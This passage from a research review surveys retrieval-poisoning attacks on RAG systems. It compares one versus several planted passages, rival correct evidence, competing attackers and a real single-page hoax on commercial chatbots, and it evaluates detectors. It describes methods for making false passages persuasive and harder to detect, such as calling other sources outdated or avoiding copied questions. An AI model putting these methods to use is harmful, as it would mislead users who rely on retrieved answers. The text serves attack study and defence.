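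These differences probably depend on the model as well as the task. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the effect of putting false evidence before or after correct evidence varied considerably between models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally less sensitive to order, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the most stable.

### An experiment that would isolate rank

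A planted passage must be among the passages the system uses, but the ToxicRAG results show that it does not have to rank first when the system retrieves five. If the system uses only one passage, the planted passage must rank first. The evidence on order within the prompt comes mostly from small open models. In those models, a planted passage's position among five usually changed its success rate by a few points, far less than differences in how attacks worded the false claim did.

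A fuller test would use the same planted passage and the same four rival passages for each question, and change only their order. At least one rival should state the correct answer, so that the model sees conflicting answers. Moving the planted passage from first place to last also moves every rival up by one, so the researchers would need to vary the order of the rivals too. Five passages can be arranged in 120 orders, but a balanced sample of these would be enough. Comparing the answers to each question across orders would then separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the question.

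The test should try both a plain false statement and a strong attack such as DenialRAG, on both large current models and small ones. Running the same questions with *k* set to 1 and letting the retriever choose the passage would measure the separate effect of the cut-off.

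## One planted passage compared with five

Planting five passages per question works better than planting one. Dahal and Xiong measured the difference by changing only the number of planted passages and keeping the attack, questions and model the same. They used PoisonedRAG, an attack whose passages copy the question and then state the false answer.

### The same attack at two budgets

The experiment used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Contriever retrieved five passages per question, and Llama-3-8B wrote the answers. The table shows how many answers contained the target string, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

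| Planted passages per question | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 (11–26) | 2 (1–7) |
| One | 60 (50–69) | 64 (54–73) |
| Five | 96 (90–98) | 92 (85–96) |

The intervals assume that the questions are independent, but each group of ten shared a poisoned corpus, so the intervals are probably a little too narrow.

One planted passage added 43 points over the clean baseline on HotpotQA, and five added 79. On Natural Questions, the gains were 62 and 90 points. One passage produced 54% of the gain from five on HotpotQA and 69% on Natural Questions.

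String matching also counts answers that mention the target in order to reject it. Counting only the answers that GPT-4o-mini classified as endorsing the target lowered the HotpotQA totals to 35 with one passage and 77 with five, and the Natural Questions totals to 42 and 59. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave no clear verdict on 25 of the five-passage answers and 11 of the one-passage answers, so the true gap may be wider than 17 points.

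The other models show a similar gap:

| Model and benchmark | None | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 8 | 57 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 19 | 80 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 5 | 72 | 98 |

Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, but on the same HotpotQA prompts it was hardly better at resisting a single planted passage. Its lower total reflects its lower clean baseline.

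In the main test, the retriever encoded up to 512 tokens of each planted passage but only 128 of each corpus passage, which might have affected retrieval. With a limit of 512 for both, the HotpotQA counts were 66 with one planted passage and 95 with five. When the retriever also used cosine similarity, the counts were 63 and 97.

### Adding planted passages one at a time

Zou and colleagues filled in the steps between one and five. They kept the number of passages in the prompt at five and varied how many of them were planted. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) for black-box PoisonedRAG with PaLM 2:

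| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

On each benchmark, a single planted passage succeeded about half as often as five. On Natural Questions, the second passage added 28 percentage points to the success rate, more than the next three together. White-box passages showed the same pattern, with success rates rising from 35–51% with one planted passage to 93–97% with five.

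In a separate test, Zou and colleagues varied the number of passages the attacker added to the corpus. The ASR rose until there were five and then levelled off, because the prompt had room for only five passages. When they kept five planted passages but had the retriever return more passages, the ASR fell. With 50 passages in the prompt, five of them planted, the attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 54% when one of five passages was planted. The number of planted passages therefore does not predict success well unless the number of clean ones is also known, although the much longer prompt may also have affected the result.

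When a system returns five passages, each extra planted passage repeats the false answer and displaces a clean passage from the prompt. If two of five clean passages about the Merrow Point lighthouse give the correct answer, 1874, one planted passage leaves at least one of them in the prompt, while five planted passages remove both. Each extra passage also gives the attacker another chance to word the false answer persuasively.

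The success rates alone are not enough to separate these effects. If each planted passage had an independent 48% chance of producing the attacker's answer, an attack with two passages would succeed 73% of the time, with three 86% and with four 93%. The observed rates on Natural Questions were 76%, 84% and 90%. These are close to the calculated rates, but a gradual loss of correct evidence would also fit them.

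### Whether one of the five is enough by itself

For every answer that contained the target string, Dahal and Xiong reran the model with only one of the planted passages at a time. When they had planted five, at least one passage reproduced the target in all 96 HotpotQA cases and in 91 of the 92 Natural Questions cases. When they had planted one, it reproduced the target in 57 of 60 HotpotQA cases and 60 of 64 Natural Questions cases.

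The result of 57 out of 60 implies that this control also removed the clean passages. If it had kept them, the prompt with one planted passage would have been the same as the original, and the model should have repeated all 60 answers, apart from any random variation in its output.

The control therefore shows what a planted passage can do when nothing contradicts it, which is Zou and colleagues' generation condition. It does not show that the passage would have succeeded against four clean ones. It also counts the best of five passages, whereas an attacker who plants only one has to choose it beforehand.

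Even so, the result shows that five planted passages do not need to reinforce one another to produce the false answer, because one of them would nearly always have been enough with no other passages in the prompt. The same was true of all 95 successes with Llama-3.1-70B and at least 94% of those with Mistral-7B. If one planted passage can produce the false answer on its own but often fails alongside clean passages, the clean passages are probably what prevents it from working.

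### Displacing rival evidence

HotpotQA marks the passages that support each correct answer, so Dahal and Xiong could check how much of this support remained in the prompt. With five planted passages, none did, because planted passages filled the top five for every question. With one, the results depended on what was left:

| Marked support still in the prompt | Questions | Answers with the target string |
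|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| Some | 57 | 31 (54%) |
| None | 22 | 19 (86%) |

When the retriever found no passage marked as supporting the correct answer, one planted passage came close to the 96% that five achieved. However, the groups are small and contain different questions. The model may also have little internal knowledge about questions for which the retriever cannot find support.

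Adding correct evidence to the same questions avoids that problem. When Zhang and colleagues did this on Natural Questions as a defence, the ASR of a single PoisonedRAG passage fell from 69% to 14%. *MIRAGE* (2025), which tests an attack written without knowledge of the user's exact question, kept one planted document and increased the number of correct documents from one to five. The attack's success rate on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, fell with every addition.

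CorruptRAG-AS, which calls other sources outdated, lost much less in Zhang and colleagues' test, falling from 97% to 80%. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 13 attacks, most attacks weakened considerably when the corpus contained more texts with the correct answer, but CorruptRAG-AS stayed strong. An attacker can thus reduce the influence of rival evidence either by crowding it out of the prompt, which takes several passages, or by giving the model a reason to disregard it, which takes only one.

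### Repetition also helps

Displacement is only part of the explanation. Dahal and Xiong repeated the HotpotQA test with ten passages in the prompt, so that five planted passages no longer filled it. The table is based on the assumption that the retriever returned every planted passage, as it nearly always does on this benchmark.

| Planted passages | Clean passages | Answers with the target string |
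|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 |
| 1 | 9 | 59 |
| 5 | 5 | 78 |
| 5 | 0 | 96 |

The first and third rows have almost the same clean evidence, the four or five best clean matches. Adding four more planted passages raised the count by 18, and then removing the clean passages raised it by another 18. With 100 questions, each increase is uncertain by roughly 10 points.

The even split between repetition and displacement probably depends on which change is made first. If the clean passages were removed first, a single planted passage would probably succeed on most questions, and repeating it would add little because there would be no clean passages left to outweigh.

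Dekel and colleagues ran a larger test, with 1,000 questions per benchmark, including the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. They used PoisonedRAG-style passages, the E5 retriever and Llama-8B, and made sure the planted passages were always in the prompt. They scored answers by string matching.

| Planted passages | Total in the prompt | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 68% | 47% | 41% |
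| 2 | 5 | 77% | 62% | 52% |
| 1 | 10 | 66% | 41% | 36% |
| 2 | 10 | 77% | 55% | 47% |
| 3 | 10 | 82% | 66% | 55% |

On all three benchmarks, attacks with two planted passages and eight clean ones succeeded more often than attacks with one planted passage and four clean ones. The planted share of the prompt was 20% in both cases, and the larger prompt had twice as many clean passages, so the gain cannot come from planted passages displacing clean ones. The comparison may understate the effect of repetition, because Dekel and colleagues put a single planted passage next to the question but placed multiple ones at random, and random placement was slightly less effective in their test of position.

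*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) studied LightRAG, a system that doesn't limit the prompt to five passages. LightRAG gives the model text passages along with descriptions from an automatically built graph of entities and their relations. The test used 150 questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and each question was run three times. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal.

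The average ASR was 13% with one planted passage, 16% with three and 24% with five. The share of answers that omitted the correct value rose from 37% to 61%. Retrieval cannot explain the increase, because the answers cited the planted passage every time even when there was only one. Clean references per answer also doubled, from about 3.5 to 7, so the planted passages appeared alongside the correct evidence rather than replacing it. However, extra planted passages can also reach the model as false statements in LightRAG's graph, which an ordinary RAG system does not have.

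### Whether planted passages must outnumber correct ones

When Zhang and colleagues introduced CorruptRAG, they argued that PoisonedRAG works only if planted passages outnumber correct ones. If so, a single planted passage could succeed only when the prompt contained no correct passage. They reported success rates of 52% to 83% for one black-box PoisonedRAG passage, which casts doubt on their claim. But the results do not settle the question, because they did not report which of the attacked prompts contained a correct passage.

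Other experiments test this more directly. In 21 of Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA prompts, one planted passage appeared alongside all the marked supporting evidence, and 10 of the answers still contained the target string. At the clean baseline rate of 17%, about four would have. In Korn's test, a clean search had returned a correct passage for every question. A plain false passage still succeeded on 32.8% of the questions, even though answers that also gave the correct answer did not count as successes.

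Outnumbering the correct passages therefore helps the attack but isn't necessary. Zou and colleagues' results also show no threshold at a majority. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the second planted passage produced the largest gain, before planted passages were a majority in the prompt.

### One purpose-built passage against five ordinary ones

CorruptRAG and AuthChain are designed to do with one planted passage what PoisonedRAG does with five. The closest available comparison is on GPT-3.5, where Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG and Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG. Both teams used Contriever, the full corpora, five retrieved passages and 100 questions per benchmark.

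| Attack on GPT-3.5 | Planted passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| PoisonedRAG (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| CorruptRAG-AS (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| CorruptRAG-AK (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 94% | 94% | 86% |

One CorruptRAG passage came within six points of the success rate of five PoisonedRAG passages on every benchmark. Its improvement over a single PoisonedRAG passage is reliable because Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks themselves. It is uncertain whether one CorruptRAG passage does better or worse than five PoisonedRAG passages, because Zou and colleagues scored answers by string matching, while Zhang and colleagues used a model as judge. The two groups may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different target answers. When Zou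 and colleagues checked the answers by hand, their success rate on Natural Questions fell from 92% to 87%, which is enough to reverse the order.

Results for a single attack show how much such differences can matter. These are all ASRs for one PoisonedRAG-style passage on Natural Questions:

| Study | Answering model | Scoring | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Model as judge | 69% |
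| Dahal and Xiong | Llama-3-8B | String matching | 64% |
| Dahal and Xiong, same answers | Llama-3-8B | Judged endorsement | 42% |
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | String matching | 48% |
| Dekel and colleagues | Llama-8B | String matching | 41% |
| Lu and colleagues | Four small models | Judge, excluding targets already given without the attack | 30–46% |

Changing only the scoring rule shifted the result for one set of answers by 22 points. Dahal and Xiong's results differ from those of Dekel and colleagues by 23 points, even though both studies used string matching and a Llama model of the same size. Their retrievers, questions and passages were different. If one study's single-passage attack scored ten points higher than another study's five-passage attack, that would be little evidence that the single-passage attack was stronger.

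In one study, Yang and colleagues' single white-box passage beat five PoisonedRAG passages, but that attacker had the reranker's parameters. A direct test of the number of planted passages would compare one CorruptRAG or AuthChain passage with five PoisonedRAG passages on the same questions, using the same model and scoring rule.

### A planted passage that needs a genuine one

The attacks described so far put the whole false answer in each planted passage. Dahal and Xiong also tested "split-knowledge" attacks, in which the planted passage contains only part of the reasoning and a genuine passage supplies the rest.

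Suppose a visitor asks, "When did the lighthouse designed by the architect of Carrow town hall open?" A genuine article names Thomas Rell as the town hall's architect. The planted passage states that Rell's lighthouse opened in 1901 and does not mention the town hall. To answer "1901" by reasoning, the model has to connect the two passages through Rell's name.

Dahal and Xiong prepared 311 cases from HotpotQA. To check whether the model combined the two passages, they ran it with both, with each alone and with neither, leaving the other retrieved passages in place. They called a case strict if the target appeared only when both were present.

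| Retriever and model | Target in clean answers | Target after planting | Planted passage enough alone | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 10 | 27 | 17 of 27 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 8 | 18 | 12 of 18 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 18 | 14 of 18 | 0 |

The most successful combination produced the target in only 27 of 311 cases, and most of those did not depend on the genuine passage. In the lighthouse example, a model that receives only the planted passage might guess that the question is about Rell's lighthouse.

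Retrieval was one obstacle, because Contriever returned both passages in only 149 cases. But even among those, only seven (less than 5%) were strict cases. The larger model produced no strict cases in 311 attempts, but this does not prove that it is immune, since a true rate of about 0.3% could easily give the same result.

Models can combine partial claims more easily when the attacker writes all of them. *InceptionRAG* splits the falsehood between two planted documents, and one pair per question succeeded more than 91% of the time on Natural Questions and 92% on HotpotQA. Adding more pairs raised the success rate substantially only on MS MARCO, where retrieval was harder. The attacker can word both documents so that the retriever returns them and their claims fit together, whereas a split-knowledge attacker must rely on the retriever to return a genuine passage.

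## Where a single passage fails

When Zhang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG with one planted passage, the retriever nearly always returned that passage, so most of the attack's failures happened after retrieval. The best-measured cause of such failures is correct passages in the same prompt.

### Adding correct evidence

Most of the sampled Natural Questions items had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, so the planted passage had little competition. To test the attack against more competition, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, added them to the corpus, and raised the number of retrieved passages from five to ten. The attacker still had one passage per question, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after these changes.

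| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

Weaker retrieval can explain very little of this. Five new texts can push a planted passage down by at most five places, so one in the top five would stay in the top ten. The texts written for other questions are unlikely to rank above it. The larger prompt probably mattered little too. When Dekel and colleagues went from five passages to ten, with one of them planted, the ASR fell by no more than 6 points. Nearly all of PoisonedRAG's loss therefore seems to come from the model reading several passages that contradict the false answer.

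The drop to 1% on HotpotQA may reflect the kind of evidence the researchers added. A clean passage on that benchmark often supports only part of the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added text to support the whole answer, so PoisonedRAG's passage no longer has the advantage of being the only complete one.

CorruptRAG kept most of its success, as expected from an attack that claims other sources are outdated. It still lost 14 to 24 points, so that claim does not completely offset the added evidence.

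These texts are a demanding test for the attacker because each was written to answer one known question. An ordinary article may mention the answer in passing or word it differently. For example, a website with five articles on the Merrow Point lighthouse might give its opening year in only one of them.

### Crowding out the planted passage

Correct texts can also defeat an attack at the retrieval stage. In their benchmark of 13 attacks, Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of each corpus by adding either 5 or 30 correct texts per target question. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, and the researchers began each one with the target question, as the attackers do. The system retrieved only five passages, so each correct text it retrieved left one less place for a planted one.

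The attacker planted five passages per question, so this was not a single-passage test. In the table, the figure in brackets is the average share of the top five retrieved passages that were planted.

| Attack, five passages per question | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
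| Natural Questions: CorruptRAG-AS | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| Natural Questions: CorruptRAG-AK | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |
| MS MARCO: PoisonedRAG, black-box | 81% (93%) | 30% (57%) | 8% (27%) |
| MS MARCO: CorruptRAG-AS | 76% (68%) | 7% (5%) | 2% (0%) |
| MS MARCO: CorruptRAG-AK | 96% (95%) | 66% (69%) | 44% (48%) |

CorruptRAG-AK, the rewritten version, held up best on the enlarged corpora. Across all five benchmarks, it succeeded on 47% to 66% of questions with 5 correct texts added and on 12% to 44% with 30. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AS fell to 14% or less on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which contradicts the paper's summary of its findings, where CorruptRAG-AS is named as an attack that stays strong on the enlarged corpora.

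CorruptRAG-AS did badly here mainly because the retriever rarely returned its passages. With 5 correct texts added to Natural Questions, they filled 7% of the top five results, so a single passage would have had roughly a 7% chance of reaching the model. The attack's 80% success rate in the single-passage test depended on the system returning ten passages, which left room for both the planted one and the five new texts. That test also used dot-product scoring, while the benchmark used cosine similarity, which had already lowered the template's retrieval on MS MARCO.

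On the same corpus, PoisonedRAG's passages filled 48% of the top five results and CorruptRAG-AK's filled 40%, but PoisonedRAG's attack success rate was 11%, compared with 50% for CorruptRAG-AK. PoisonedRAG's passages were reaching the prompt, but the model was favoring the correct texts there.

An attack that fails to produce its target answer can still keep the system from answering correctly. Without an attack, the system answered 98% of the Natural Questions items correctly from the corpus with 5 added texts. With PoisonedRAG's passages present, it answered 65% correctly and gave the target answer to 11%. The remaining quarter or so got some other response, such as a different wrong answer or a refusal, and these count as failed attacks in the ASR.

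### Retrieving more passages

Even if correct evidence defeats the attack, retrieving more passages may not help. When Zhang and colleagues raised *k* from 5 to 30 on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, still with one planted passage per question, CorruptRAG's ASR stayed about the same.

Their benchmark suggests why. On the original Natural Questions corpus, only one of the top five passages from a clean search supported the correct answer for most questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, a larger *k* then adds mostly irrelevant text, because the corpus contains few other passages with the answer. In the lighthouse example, the sixth to thirtieth passages might cover other lighthouses, local shipping and the history of the harbour without contradicting the 1901 date.

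A larger *k* can even help the attacker by letting in a planted passage that had ranked just below the cut-off. The benchmark shows signs of this on the Natural Questions corpus with 5 correct texts added, where both versions of CorruptRAG became more successful as *k* increased. For most other attacks, the extra planted passages retrieved with a larger *k* made no difference because the prompt also contained enough correct text to outweigh them.

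Lu and colleagues tested ToxicRAG, AuthChain and CorruptRAG-AS with *k* set to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, using Llama-3-8B to generate the answers. They found that increasing *k* affected the attacks differently, but did not identify a cause.

Their small corpora make the result hard to apply elsewhere. On Natural Questions, a *k* of 100 retrieved nearly half the index, including many false passages about other questions. In a corpus of millions of passages, the hundredth-best match would almost always be clean. Lu and colleagues also note that the largest prompts may have exceeded the model's input limit, in which case the model would not have received every retrieved passage.

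Retrieving more passages should therefore help when other correct passages rank just below the cut-off, but do little when the first few results already include every passage that gives the answer.

### Earlier turns in a conversation

Most experiments use the target question on its own, but a chatbot user often reaches it after several related questions. *One Shot Dominance* tests this with GPT-3.5. A language model wrote three rounds of dialogue leading up to each target question, and the researchers inserted them before the question as conversation history, leaving the question's wording unchanged. Each attack planted one passage per question.

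| Attack | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | 90% → 61% | 74% → 54% | 74% → 57% |
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 27% | 47% → 16% | 54% → 24% |
| HijackRAG | 57% → 48% | 39% → 28% | 40% → 29% |

AuthChain lost an average of 22 points across the three benchmarks, and PoisonedRAG lost 34. HijackRAG, which relies on an instruction, lost an average of only 10 and overtook PoisonedRAG on every benchmark.

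The paper suggests this may be because the earlier dialogue contained evidence for the correct answer. That would fit the order of the losses, since a plain false statement is easier to contradict than one with an endorsement, and an instruction does not depend on evidence. But the test had no version with an unrelated conversation of the same length, so it cannot separate the effect of supporting evidence from that of a longer prompt.

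Conversation can also interfere with retrieval. Suppose a visitor asks where Merrow Point is, then who designed its lighthouse, and finally "When did it open?" A retriever can do little with the last question on its own, so many systems first have a model rewrite it to make sense without the earlier ones. The attacker has to anticipate the rewritten question, which may differ from the one in the planted passage.

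Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also tested the attacks in simulated five-turn conversations, again with five planted passages per question. A language model wrote each conversation so that the last question meant the same as the target question but was worded differently, with pronouns in place of the main names. The system rewrote that last question before searching. The attacks became less effective, which the researchers attribute mainly to the rewriting.

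Scripted conversations may make the attacker's task harder than it would be in real ones. The model that wrote the benchmark's dialogue was given the correct answer, so the assistant's earlier replies were probably accurate. In a real conversation, the attacked system would write those replies. If an earlier question had already retrieved the planted passage, the replies might repeat the false claim and make it more persuasive the next time, a case neither test covers.

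### Several attackers with different answers

The questions most worth attacking may attract more than one attacker. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the examples of rival parties during an election and companies whose products people compare. Each attacker wants a different answer, so each has to overcome the others as well as the correct evidence.

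The researchers had seven attacks compete on questions from Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever and Llama-3-8B as the answering model. GPT-4o generated eight plausible false answers to each question. In each round, two or more randomly chosen attackers targeted the same question with different false answers. The researchers repeated the round until each attacker had tried each answer, so that no attack would win because it had been given an easier one.

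The table compares four of the attacks. The retrieval score (F1) combines the share of retrieved passages that belong to the attacker with the share of the attacker's passages that the system retrieves. Its maximum is 1.

| Attack | ASR alone | ASR against rivals | Retrieval score: alone → against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% | 0.98 → 0.18 |
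| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% | 0.97 → 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 → 0.16 |

Most attacks failed because rivals displaced them from the search results. GASLITE, which puts most effort into matching the retriever, kept almost all of its places and won far more often than the rest. AdvDecoding usually beat black-box PoisonedRAG when the two competed, even though its attack success rate was 25 points lower when each attacked alone.

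Here too, each attacker planted several passages per question, so the contests make the problem look worse than it is for attackers with only one passage. Two or three attackers' single passages can all fit in the top five, so they would compete mainly over which answer the model gives, with one passage supporting each answer.

In a test close to that situation, Chen and colleagues placed the best passage from each attack directly among the retrieved results, so every attacker had exactly one passage there. GASLITE still performed best, so its wording was persuasive as well as easy to retrieve. AdvDecoding's wording was less persuasive than black-box PoisonedRAG's, which suggests that AdvDecoding's earlier wins came from retrieval.

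Suppose two attackers each plant a CorruptRAG passage that calls the correct year, 1874, outdated, but one promotes 1901 and the other promotes 1889. Neither passage gives the model a reason to reject the other's false year. The contests did not include CorruptRAG, so how a model would respond is unknown.

Timing can also matter. ContentPoison, one of the weaker attacks, succeeded on 36% of questions when used alone. When it and CorpusPoison, another of the weaker attacks, planted their passages at the same time, ContentPoison succeeded on 10%. It succeeded on none when it went first, and on 40% when it went second and had access to CorpusPoison's passages. These figures come from only 20 questions because ContentPoison takes so much computing time.

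In these contests, a system can be inaccurate even when each attacker's ASR is low. If two attackers each succeed half the time with different answers, every answer the user receives is false.

### Newer models and search agents

The models in these tests are mostly old or small. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 13 attacks included ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. They found all ten substantially vulnerable, even Claude. Chen and colleagues report that their findings about rival attackers also held with Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Both studies planted several passages per question. All of these models now have newer replacements.

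The benchmark's standard prompt may also have disadvantaged the more capable models. It limited responses to the final answer, as brief as possible and without explanation. A model that detected a conflict between passages could not mention it without breaking those instructions, whereas a commercial chatbot can tell the user that its sources disagree.

The newest models in the single-passage studies are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which Zhurekbay and colleagues tested. CorruptRAG-AK had a high success rate on GPT-5.5, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. None of these studies tested a single planted passage against the strongest models available in late 2026, and results from GPT-3.5 or Llama-3-8B are a poor substitute for testing them.

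Unlike an ordinary RAG system, a search agent plans its own steps, writes its own search queries and can look for more sources before answering. Later searches could expose a false claim by returning a correct page, but each one is also another chance to retrieve the planted passage.

None of the studies discussed here shows how often a single planted page would both reach a commercial search agent and change its answer. The closest test is Zhu and colleagues' study of deep research agents, but the researchers placed the misleading documents among the agents' sources, so it measures whether agents adopt misleading claims more than whether they retrieve them. Their test of Google's commercial agent also used three documents per task, not one.

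The benchmark includes an agent too, but a much simpler one that answered commonsense questions using a memory of 10,000 stored entries. The attackers stored each malicious entry under the embedding of its target question, so the entry matched that question perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found the agent highly vulnerable, but the test did not require attackers to predict what an agent would search for.

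Another design, FLARE, has the model draft an answer and retrieves passages only if the model assigns that draft a low probability. Zhang and colleagues found it strongly resistant to poisoning. Skipping retrieval keeps poisoned passages away from the model, but only for questions that the model can answer confidently from its internal knowledge. FLARE would do little to protect a question about the year a minor lighthouse opened, which the model would have to look up.

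### Questions with almost no published evidence

Evidence for the correct answer can protect against a poisoned passage only if someone has published that evidence. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, one PoisonedRAG passage usually succeeded when the prompt contained no text marked as supporting the correct answer. An attacker who chooses an obscure question may therefore not need to claim that other sources are outdated or invent an endorsement.

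Although the Natural Questions corpus is large, few of the passages retrieved from it support the correct answer. Attack success rates on that corpus are therefore a better guide to attacks on thinly documented facts than on subjects that many websites cover in detail.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tried something similar on live AI search in early 2026. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes getting a tip that a post on one's own website could change the output of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search's AI summaries. Germain then wrote an article for a personal website with little traffic, with a made-up ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, supposedly based on a contest in South Dakota.

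Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that the effort took about 20 minutes and that both ChatGPT and Gemini then recognised Germain's hot-dog eating. It adds that Google's data showed almost no search interest in the subject, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

This is evidence that a single page can influence commercial systems, which the benchmark experiments do not test. It does not show that the page could have beaten a correct answer, because no correct ranking existed. The models had no internal knowledge of the subject and, as far as the published accounts show, no other page to compare it with. This was also not a controlled experiment, and a success rate cannot be estimated because the accounts do not include the number of trials or a list of retrieved pages.

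The security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the case in a blog post, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Despite the title, retrieval is a more likely route than training, because Germain received the tip only a couple of weeks before the interview. That is very little time for a new page to enter a model's training data and for the retrained model to be released.

On 25 February 2026, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's post quoted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot. The answer described the ranking as deliberately fake and explained how Germain had used it to test other chatbots. This is one unverified answer from a system that may never have repeated the ranking, but it is consistent with the effect of rival evidence. By then news outlets had reported the hoax, and a search could return their articles alongside Germain's page.

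## Detecting and containing a lone passage

Papers that introduce single-passage attacks usually present them as harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CorruptRAG, argue that each extra planted text raises the risk of detection, and *One Shot Dominance* makes the same argument for AuthChain. That depends on what the detector measures. A detector that checks for near-duplicates would miss a lone passage, but one that checks for outliers could flag it among clean passages.

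### A passage that matches too well

A planted passage that copies the question can score much higher than any clean passage, so a score-gap detector flags a prompt when one passage matches the question far better than the rest. Suppose a planted passage about the Merrow Point lighthouse scores 0.95 and the clean passages score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70. The gap between the top two scores is 0.14, up from 0.03 before the attack. If the attacker plants five such passages, the top scores might be 0.95, 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93, and the gap disappears.

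Dahal and Xiong tested this on PoisonedRAG passages, which copy the question. They set the detector's threshold on 500 clean questions so that it would flag about 1% of them, and had the system decline to answer any question it flagged. The table shows how many successful attacks the detector caught, counting an attack as successful if the answer contained the target string.

| Benchmark and answering model | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
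|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

This detector catches one planted passage far more easily than five. A related measure, the spread of the five scores, gave nearly the same results. The pattern also held on HotpotQA when Dahal and Xiong encoded all passages at the same length and used cosine similarity (61 of 63 caught with one passage, 0 of 97 with five). The detector may do better on HotpotQA because its questions are longer, so a copied question makes up more of the planted passage.

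An attack that plants five passages can also be detected. Dahal and Xiong tried a detector that treats an unusually low fifth-best score as suspicious. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, it rated every poisoned prompt as less suspicious than every clean one, because even the lowest-scoring of the five matched the question closely. Flagging unusually high fifth-best scores instead would have perfectly separated the poisoned prompts from the clean ones. Dahal and Xiong did not reverse the rule because that would have meant tuning the detector to an attack they had already seen.

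Score-gap detection also works only when the planted passage scores well above the others. In the original lighthouse example, the planted passage scored 0.76 and came third, so there was no gap to detect. AuthChain and ToxicRAG passages often ranked below a clean one in Lu and colleagues' tests, so this method would probably miss many of those attacks.

### Searching for the copied question

A more direct method is to search each retrieved passage for the question itself. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) slide a window the length of the question along the passage and discard the passage if any stretch is more than about 80% similar to the question, character by character. They tested this filter on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, using the top five retrieved passages and a language model as judge.

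CorruptRAG-AS, with one planted passage per question, succeeded on only 4.0% to 9.5% of questions across the three benchmarks and three open models. When the copied question was replaced with a paraphrase, and Jung and colleagues had a small language model check for close paraphrases as well, the attack success rate (ASR) on HotpotQA was still only 6.3%.

The CamoDocs attack does not copy the question. It mixes false claims with harmless text on the same subject and changes some of the words to spread the planted passages' embeddings apart. With Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 75.2% of HotpotQA questions despite the question filter, and on 7.8% when the researchers added the question to each passage. But CamoDocs plants ten passages per question, and spreading out embeddings would not help an attacker who plants only one.

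AuthChain is the better example of a single passage that does not copy the question. Its passages also read more naturally, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. Their average perplexity was 33.4, compared with 69.9 for PoisonedRAG and 381.1 for HijackRAG. A perplexity filter would therefore be unlikely to catch AuthChain's passages. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 13 attacks, which used several planted passages per question, such a filter lowered even PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions only from 62% to 60%.

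### Grouping similar passages

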